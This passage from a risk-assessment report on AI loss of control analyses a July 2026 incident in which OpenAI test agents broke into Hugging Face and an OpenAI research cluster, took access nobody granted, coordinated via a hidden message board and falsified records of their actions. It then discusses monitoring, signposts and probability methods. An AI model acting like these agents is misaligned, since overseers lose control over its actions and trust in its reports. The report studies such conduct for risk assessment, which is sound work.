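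The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would disqualify an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on a check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

After Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI (2026) announced later that month that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the activity, and had restricted researchers' access to it.

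This was a precursor to loss of control. It did not meet the definition used in these assessments, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. It provides different evidence about each link in the storyline.

The support is strongest for capability. Five months after Bengio and colleagues published their judgement, agents were combining several abilities over days on real systems, dividing up the work and changing course when something failed. When OpenAI rebuilt the software store, it erased the agents' message board without its security team realising the board existed, and the agents re-created it. But the incident is poor evidence that a system could survive by itself, because OpenAI supplied the computing power and the agents never had to find their own. When many runs ended at once on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, all the central coordinators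 of the attack stopped too, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

The evidence on propensity is mixed. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although they often recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified them in small trials. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely tried to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part. The incident therefore supports the claim that a capable system will break rules to reach a goal. It gives much less support to the claim that such a system will work against the people trying to correct it, since nobody tried to correct the agents until near the end.

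OpenAI also found later that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. If outsiders confirm this, the test conditions explain much of the behaviour. That would be reassuring about the product, but less so about a developer's internal work, where OpenAI had left those protections off.

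The incident exposed a gap in the deployment link, though it did not test the link as written because no public service depended on these agents. In the storyline, people give a system access to important resources, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to withhold such access from unproven systems. In July the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. The deployment claim should now be that people will either give a system dangerous access or fail to prevent the system from taking it. Limits on permissions remain a good safeguard, but only to the extent that the software enforces them.

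The outcome counts against the recovery link. People regained control within days of the alert, and no service that the public relies on had to close. OpenAI did have to delay training, and its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold in late August. Detection was also slow, coming eleven days after the message board reappeared. The company estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the investigation to improve how well its monitors recognise such behaviour. Future recoveries may be harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties on which oversight depends are weakening, some faster than expected.

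Much of this comes from an investigation by three people who spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. They had so many records that they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it tended to describe the agents' conduct charitably. OpenAI also chose the period they could investigate, which ended on 13 July, before the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The week of that intrusion matters most to an assessor interested in recovery, and the only account of it is OpenAI's.

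A second incident makes it harder to blame one company. In August, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests and by October could resume most of its evaluations. But both incidents happened while evaluators were asking agents to hack, so neither shows how often agents would do anything similar in ordinary work such as processing invoices.

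### The forecast revision of November 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the "superhuman AI researcher" sharply earlier. The group uses this term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without them. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this milestone soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

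Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

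The forecasters then extrapolated the recent pace without assuming further acceleration, which gives the new milestone by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027, and adding an estimate for May 2026 moved the median later.

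These methods agree, but they are less independent than they appear because most of them depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or both. The estimate is also uncertain. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think such errors are unlikely to change their main conclusions.

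An assessor can still use the revision as evidence on capability. A system that a company would prefer to its entire research staff could presumably run long projects without help, so the link looks likely to hold sooner than a seven-month doubling time suggests. The forecast contains no evidence about what such a system would tend to do with its abilities, or whether people could stop it. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align such a system and that a pause is urgent, but an assessment should record this separately as a judgement about propensity.

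### Setting signposts

The July incident is a good argument for naming signposts in advance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The people who handled the resulting outage in July did not know what this meant, and nobody had decided beforehand which observations should stop the tests.

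The three signposts below belong to the storyline of active loss of control. Their thresholds are illustrative, and a panel would have to debate them.

| Link | Observation that would strengthen it | Observation that would weaken it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | On an isolated network, a system keeps a plan going for a week while a skilled team tries to stop it | In two successive rounds of the same test, the team stops every leading system within a day | Government testing institutes |
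| Propensity | In ordinary use, systems from two developers hide their actions from the people checking them, and outside investigators confirm it | Over three generations of more capable models, unauthorised actions per thousand tasks keep falling, including on impossible tasks | Independent investigators with access to company records |
| Recovery | Operators need more than 30 days from the first unauthorised action to stop it, or must close an essential public service to do so | In unannounced drills, operators of essential services isolate their AI systems and run without them for a week | Regulators of banking, energy and health |

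The signpost for recovery needs precise wording, because the July incident would have caused an argument over when to start counting. OpenAI took 11 days to start stopping the agents if we count from the day the message board reappeared, but 68 days if we count from the first message that an agent left in May, during training. Both starting points are defensible, so a panel should choose one before an incident occurs.

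Even a numerical threshold leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings meant Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic had said days before that it "may imminently meet" it. Because Anthropic had published the threshold months earlier, the disagreement was at least about something specific, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to change the definition afterwards. It would also help if someone outside the company decided whether the threshold had been met.

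### How often to revise

Bengio and colleagues published their finding on autonomous operation in February 2026, and by mid-July it needed a substantial correction. A panel that reports once a year would not correct it until the following winter. By then, if task length doubles every four to seven months, leading systems could manage tasks roughly three to eight times as long as in February 2026.

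It seems reasonable to check the signposts every three months and to print a review date next to each finding about current capability. The other links probably change more slowly, so a yearly review would do unless a serious incident occurs. Most updates could fit in a short note, which would suit the UN panel's planned thematic briefs. METR meant to repeat its own exercise after about eight months.

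Constant revision also has drawbacks. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts roughly quarterly, and Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer moved by more than a year in three months. Such shifts are fine for forecasters who publish their reasoning, but a government would struggle to plan around them. A panel could log new evidence every quarter and change its judgement on a link only when the evidence reaches a signpost or a reviewer shows that the signpost was badly chosen.

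### The hindsight trap

After a dramatic incident, assessors can easily interpret every later test result as confirming the storyline, and if they do, they could never learn that it was wrong. They would take a breakout as support, explain a failed attempt by saying the agents were not yet capable enough, and explain good behaviour by saying the agents must have recognised the test.

To weigh an observation, assessors need to ask how probable it would be if the storyline were false. Suppose that one account has capable systems tending to work against their overseers, and a rival account has them cutting corners to pass tests but accepting correction. Agents that attack another company to find out how a test is scored fit both. If the chance of seeing this is 60% on the first account and 40% on the rival, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, which moves someone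 who began at 50% to 60%. Now suppose that agents hid from the investigators and carried on after people had told them to stop. If the chance of that were 30% on the first account and 1% on the rival, the odds would multiply by 30, and someone who began at 50% would move to about 97%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the July incident should move opinion a good deal on what agents can do and only modestly on whether they would resist correction.

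Incident counts are also misleading unless assessors know how many chances there were for an incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 on the main message board were a small minority, concentrated among those with impossible tasks. Reported incidents across the industry could rise because systems are getting worse, because companies are running many more of them, or because more people are looking. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious. If the logs also recorded how many agents were running and what they were doing, assessors could tell these explanations apart.

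METR's judgement from early 2026 deserves more weight than most later commentary because METR made it before the incident. METR had written that agents could plausibly start small rogue operations but not highly robust ones. If the agents had withstood every attempt to remove them, METR would have underestimated their robustness.

Forecasters have also published results that counted against their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Someone who read only the November update could miss that the evidence in February had pointed to a slower schedule than the scenario's. A panel should record such results when they arrive, including those that a later surprise seems to cancel.

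Evidence against the propensity link might come from repeating the July conditions with a more capable model. Evaluators would again give thousands of agents impossible exercises, this time on a properly isolated network. If the agents reported that the exercises were impossible and stopped, and kept doing so when independent testers made the set-up harder to recognise, the assessors should judge the link less likely, even if the model were the most capable ever tested.

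## Stating how likely the outcome is when no estimate is reliable

Assessors who have a storyline and some evidence about its links still need an answer when a minister asks how likely the outcome is. They can leave likelihood out, say it is unknown, give a likelihood that applies only if certain links hold, give a bound, or report the range of experts' judgements. One assessment may need several of these, because the evidence can be much better for some links than for others.

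| Way of stating likelihood | When it fits | How readers may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The finding concerns something else, such as the consequences | They take silence for reassurance |
| "Unknown" | Experts disagree about the mechanism, and no record or theory narrows the probability | They hear "negligible" or "fifty-fifty" |
| Conditional on stated links | Experts understand some links much better than others | They forget the "if" |
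| A bound | A long record under stable conditions, or a physical limit, excludes part of the range | They take the bound for the estimate |
| A range of expert judgements | The experts gave reasons, and the assessors can describe who took part | They remember only the median |

For loss of control over the coming decades, "unknown" is usually the right word for the likelihood of the overall outcome. A panel that never tried to estimate anything could also write "unknown", so a panel that uses the word should show which calculations it tried and why they failed.

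### Bounds from a clean record

The four clean years since ChatGPT came out rule out only yearly chances of loss of control above about 53%. For n clean years, and a yearly chance p that never changes, the same calculation gives this 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After the first three years without the outcome, the 95% upper confidence bound on its annual probability was 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. Ten years without it would lower the bound to 26%, and reaching 1% would take about 300 years.

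The 63% figure means that a yearly chance above 63% would have produced three clean years less than one time in twenty. It is not an estimate, and it doesn't mean that the true chance has a 95% probability of being lower. To get an actual probability, a statistician has to start from a prior belief, and with so little data the result depends mostly on that belief. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, gives 20% for the next year after three clean ones. Someone who started out sure that the chance was below 1% would still think so.

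The calculation also assumes that the systems stay the same. If the chance had grown tenfold each year, from 0.1% to 1% to 10%, three years without the outcome would still have been 89% likely.

For the very worst outcomes, the fact that they have not happened is also weak evidence that they are unlikely, because nobody would be around to observe them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might destroy the planet. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and that the Earth is still here. The collider had been running on this argument for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw. For AI, the objection applies only to loss-of-control scenarios that would leave no observers.

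Physicists used evidence about when planets formed to correct their bound, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. AI researchers have no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, because advanced AI systems have not existed in nature for billions of years. Their best evidence is about current systems and soon goes out of date. For example, METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside four companies could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. That finding supports a low likelihood of lasting loss of control for those agents, but not for their successors.

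### Multiplying the links

If every link in a storyline has to hold, the probability of the outcome is a product:

P = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁ and L₂) × …

An assessor could split active loss of control into five links: a system becomes capable enough, it acquires an unintended goal, the developer's tests miss that goal, the system gains access to important services, and people fail to regain control. The probability of the outcome is the product of each link's probability given that the earlier ones hold. If each of these conditional probabilities is 0.2, the product is 0.03%. At 0.5 it is 3%, and at 0.8 it is 33%. Two experts who disagree only moderately about each link could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand on the outcome.

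The product also depends on how finely the assessor cuts the chain. Ten links at 0.8 give 11%, so someone can make an outcome look three times less likely by cutting every link in two and giving each half the old figure. (Each half should have had about 0.89.)

Multiplying the links' probabilities gives the probability of only one route to the outcome, so leaving out other routes biases the estimate of the total downward. For example, the five links above omit the case where a malicious person directs a system to escape control, which requires no unintended goal. If the chain gives 3% and the malicious route has a 2% probability, the total could be as high as 5%.

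Ignoring the dependence between links can bias the result in either direction. Suppose an expert gives each of the five links 80%, without assuming that the others hold. Multiplying these gives 33%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It would be 80% if all the links fail in the same circumstances, for example because AI progress stalls. It would be zero if each link fails in a different fifth of the possible futures, so that one of them always fails. Something like this could happen if visible misbehaviour made companies more careful about access. Experts therefore have to judge each link assuming that the earlier ones hold, which is difficult. Someone who thinks a system is unlikely to acquire a hostile goal may struggle to imagine how well companies would restrain a system that had one.

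Joe Carlsmith's report on AI that seeks power is the best-known calculation of this kind. According to the FAQ page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe at more than 10%, while reviewers reached various other figures even though they used the same model.

Bates estimates the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, but argues that this average misleads when the uncertainty about each link spans orders of magnitude. For example, suppose each of the five links is equally likely to have a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, independently of the others. The average product is 3%, but half the time the product is about 0.5% or less. The average is that high only because of a few combinations in which nearly all the links have the higher probability. Bates prefers to show the whole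 distribution, and assessors should too. But the average still matters, because a government comparing expected losses has to count those few combinations.

A panel can best use the chain of conditional probabilities to find out which disagreement matters most. If experts agree on four links to within a few percentage points but disagree widely on whether people could regain control, drills and shutdown tests are more useful than another survey. A panel that publishes the product of the probabilities should also publish low and high estimates of it, and name the routes to the outcome that the chain leaves out.

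### When the reassuring argument may be wrong

Sometimes an expert does offer a very small probability, perhaps because a company has argued in detail that its system cannot escape control. Ord and colleagues show why such a figure needs adjusting. The expert has really estimated the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

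P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

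A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One influential safety paper on the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the paper's upper limit on the risk.

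Ord and colleagues divide such errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody knew about radioactivity. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a model error. Its designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The Hugging Face break-in resembles Castle Bravo. OpenAI knew that its agents might cheat, but it did not account for the shared software store through which the isolated agents could exchange messages.

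An assessment can guard against a flawed argument by adding a second one that does not depend on it. Physicists argued that any black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate at once. They added that any black holes that did not evaporate would keep an electric charge, and that the Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays shows charged black holes to be harmless. Finally, they argued that stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. An AI developer could similarly argue that its system lacks the ability to escape, that monitoring would catch an attempt, and that operators could isolate the system anyway. But these arguments are not fully independent, because a system able to hide its abilities from testers might also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

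The formula mostly corrects claims of near-certainty. If an expert puts the risk at 10% and there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, the corrected figure lies between 9.9% and 10.9%, which is almost the same. An estimate of one in a million has to be raised because the reasoning behind it may be flawed, and a claim that catastrophe is 99.99% certain would have to be lowered for the same reason.

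The formula also needs an input that nobody can measure, the risk if the argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who makes the correction has to guess. The correction is useful even if the guess is poor. Someone who insists that the risk is one in a million must believe that the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the risk if there is one, is less than one in a million, and a panel can ask them why.

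### The forecasting tournament of 2022

When assessors cannot calculate a reliable probability, they can ask people who have thought about the question. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other areas of risk or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which participants made forecasts and gave reasons meant to improve the forecasts of others. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasons and for predicting what other participants would say.

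The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

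Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of debate, despite financial incentives. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially about distant dates, because those forecasts would not soon be tested. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

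The institute then held a smaller, more intensive exchange among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

Three features of the 2022 tournament limit what anyone can conclude from its medians. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a side survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute thought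 the effect would be weaker among participants used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI reached on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. Both groups did poorly in forecasting whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which one did. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

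The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both had expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Their individual forecasts were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. The most important result for assessors is that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

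Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

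Todd chose which forecasts to examine and had argued publicly for fast progress, but he includes his own wrong forecasts, which also underestimated the pace. He notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far, so the errors concern what AI systems can do. If an expert in 2022 gave loss of control a tiny probability because capable systems seemed decades away, that reason is now much weaker. But if the expert's reason was that people would notice and contain a misbehaving system, Todd's scoring doesn't test it.

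### Likelihoods with an "if"

A conditional likelihood lets a panel avoid the question of how fast AI will progress, on which forecasters have done so badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is a good model. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel answered separately for a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

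| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A minister can combine these rows with a separate judgement about the pace of AI progress, and revise that judgement without commissioning a new survey. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027, would presumably use the lower row.

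The fivefold difference by 2100 can't be attributed to faster progress alone, because a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation. The institute claims only to have partly isolated the effect. The survey closed a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the forecasters could not take it into account.

Panels could use the same form for the links between events in a storyline. They could ask, for example, how likely operators are to regain control if a system has already taken over part of a company's network. AI may soon make such questions easy to ask. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A panel that used AI forecasts of loss of control would also need to consider whether the AI had a stake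 in the answer.

The definition of the outcome matters as much as the condition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds, with access to one another's reasons. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities by 2030, assuming no new safeguards. That is more than 20 times the figure for 2030 in the lower row of the table. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, less than Hurricane Katrina caused. The category also includes misuse and accidents, so 21.5% is not an estimate of the probability of loss of control.

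The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in those five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, which probably few of the experts believe. The risks overlap, so this calculation is too crude to refute the experts' estimates, but it is a reason to take the ranking more seriously than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

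### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with a record of similar past events, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. They find no similar events for AI extinction. Astronomers have a theory that lets them extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which the sceptic could trust if the forecaster had been right before.

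They then show that track records cannot establish whether a forecaster's estimates for rare events are reliable. Their example compares a forecaster who always reports the true probability with one who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better, an evaluator using a common scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts. With another common rule, the evaluator would need about a trillion.

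They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it. Their political objection is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and "forecasters feel that it is 3%" isn't one. If a minister multiplied even a 1% risk by billions of lives, almost any restriction would look worthwhile.

The evidence since 2024 supports their main point, because the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts gave no indication of whose long-run fears to trust. But it counts against their claim that superforecasters deserve more weight than AI experts, because the superforecasters did worse on AI.

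In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who disclosed working for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that assigning probabilities to unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman argued that probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. The point about checking is sound for AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can usefully forecast, but not for extinction, because nobody could score those forecasts.

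A better reply is that governments cannot avoid judging the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management often has to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments, because doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the launch without data from large trials. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two of them can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

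Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that no estimate of the probability of extinction is good enough to put into a cost-benefit calculation. But if an assessment omits the estimates, ministers will still hear them from individual experts. It seems better to print the range, explain who gave the estimates and why, and state that nobody has been able to validate them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and ministers need to know the range to do that. Whether a policy still makes sense at the low end depends on its cost and on the probability at which it would break even.

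A panel should not merge the estimates into one number. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters also use, is about 1.5%, so a choice of method that few readers would notice changes the answer more than sixfold. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* warns more generally against combining experts' single best guesses, and finds that adding experts can even make the combination worse. It recommends asking each expert for a full probability distribution and combining those. For loss of control, the distributions would show whether the sceptics are sure of their low figures or guessing.

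### Whether "low-likelihood" is the right label

The figures above could support calling loss of control "low-likelihood." On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%. That range includes even the 20% estimate from the concerned group in the 2024 exchange, as well as the 10% that the median expert gave for a catastrophe this century after rapid progress.

These figures mostly estimate the chance of extinction, or of a catastrophe on a similar scale, but people could lose control of AI systems without anyone dying. An expert's probability for loss of control must be at least as high as their probability for extinction caused by it, and could be much higher. The experts in the UK government's 2023 paper ranged from those who thought loss of control very unlikely to those who expected it by default, so they would not all call it a low-likelihood outcome.

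Ordinary readers also don't use the IPCC's scale, and few would call a 20% chance of a nuclear meltdown low. The Paris workshop's objection to the term applies in full, because nobody has assessed the long-run likelihood of loss of control and found it low.

The label "low-likelihood, high-impact" is useful because it connects AI assessments to methods that governments already know from the IPCC. A panel could keep it as a chapter title and use the IPCC's definition, which includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known". For loss of control, "high-impact outcome of unknown likelihood" is more accurate. If a panel had tested a particular generation of systems, it could still call loss of control unlikely for those systems over the next few months, but it should date the claim.

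The case against the label "low-likelihood" is strongest for the gradual handover of decisions to AI, because assessors don't have even a range of guesses to report for it. Neither the tournament nor the two 2026 surveys included a separate question about its probability, and a question about how many people will die would not capture it.

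## Writing the finding so that it is neither buried nor exaggerated

A panel that judges the likelihood of loss of control to be unknown can still mislead people by where it puts the finding and how it words it. Most people will see the finding only in a summary, a headline or one quoted sentence, so the wording has to be accurate even when read without the rest of the report.

### Where the finding goes

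The IPCC put its high-warming storyline in a box in the technical summary of its 2021 report. In a box, assessors can define an outcome and explain the evidence in one place, and readers can see that the material has a different standing from the central projections. Some readers skip boxes, and the IPCC guarded against this by also writing in the summary for policymakers that outcomes such as ice-sheet collapse "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment".

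In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted boxes to deaths linked to flattering chatbots, election deepfakes and the hacking abilities of the newest models. It covered loss of control in about 80 words, as one of nine lettered points about AI agents. The boxes mostly describe things that have happened, which is a fair reason to give them more space, but 80 words is too few to define loss of control and explain the disagreement among experts and the state of the evidence. A short finding in the main text, with the storyline in a box beside it, would have been better.

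The panel's executive summary warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is novices using AI for fraud, hacking, disinformation and biotechnology, and the next sentence mentions control over autonomous systems. Readers can't tell whether the catastrophe is a wave of fraud, an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, although the evidence for each is very different. Assessors should name the outcome whenever they use the word "catastrophic".

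It is harder to decide how much space to give an outcome beside documented harms. Equal space makes the evidence look equally strong, while space in proportion to severity would give loss of control most of the report. It seems better to give each entry the length it needs and label the kind of evidence behind it. The panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, a harm from ordinary use. Its finding that AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down comes from laboratories. Permanent loss of control is an inference from such results and could be labelled as one.

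Impact and likelihood should normally appear in the same sentence, because journalists quote single sentences. If a disaster follows, "nobody can estimate the probability" is harder to misread than "unlikely". Consequences that depend on the outcome occurring need their own sentence, as in the IPCC's account of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation.

### A pattern with six parts

A complete finding on a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome has six parts:

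1. Outcome: what would happen, how severe it would be and whether people could reverse it.
2. Mechanism: how it could come about, in terms of what systems and people do.
3. Conditions: the links that must hold, with the evidence on the ones that sceptics dispute.
4. Likelihood status: whether the likelihood is estimated, bounded, conditional, disputed or unknown.
5. Confidence: how good the evidence is for a particular claim, and how far experts agree on it.
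6. Signposts: observations that would make the assessors think the outcome more likely or less likely.

Saying that an outcome "may" or "could" happen does not count as stating its likelihood, because both words apply equally to common and extremely rare events.

Readers easily mistake "low confidence" for "improbable", so writers should attach the confidence rating to a claim about one of the conditions or to a dated claim about current systems.

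### One paragraph written three ways

Here is a paragraph that commits omission:

> AI agents now carry out longer tasks with less supervision. This benefits research and software development but also makes oversight harder. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI gained access to another company's systems. OpenAI stopped the tests and has since improved its monitoring. Developers need better ways to check that agents are reliable.

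Here is the same subject with overstatement:

> Humanity is losing control of AI. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI, attacked another company and covered their tracks. Scientists cannot guarantee that anyone will stop the next escape. As AI systems grow more capable, they will resist every attempt to correct them, and the result could be human extinction.

And here it is by the pattern, with illustrative confidence ratings:

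> People could permanently lose control of advanced AI systems, and the evidence does not support any estimate of the probability, high or low. This could happen if a system pursued a goal its developers did not intend and worked against people who tried to correct it. The system would have to be able to withstand opposition for weeks, tend to use that ability against human control, and have or gain access to important services, and people would have to fail to regain control. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. This shows that agents can sustain an attack for days, but it is weak evidence that they would resist correction, and people regained control within days of noticing. We have medium confidence that some systems will be able to withstand opposition for weeks within five years, and low confidence in any judgement about the other conditions.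 Experts disagree about whether the outcome is plausible. We would consider it more likely if a skilled team tried for a week to stop a system on an isolated network and failed, and less likely if operators of essential services could isolate their AI systems in unannounced drills.

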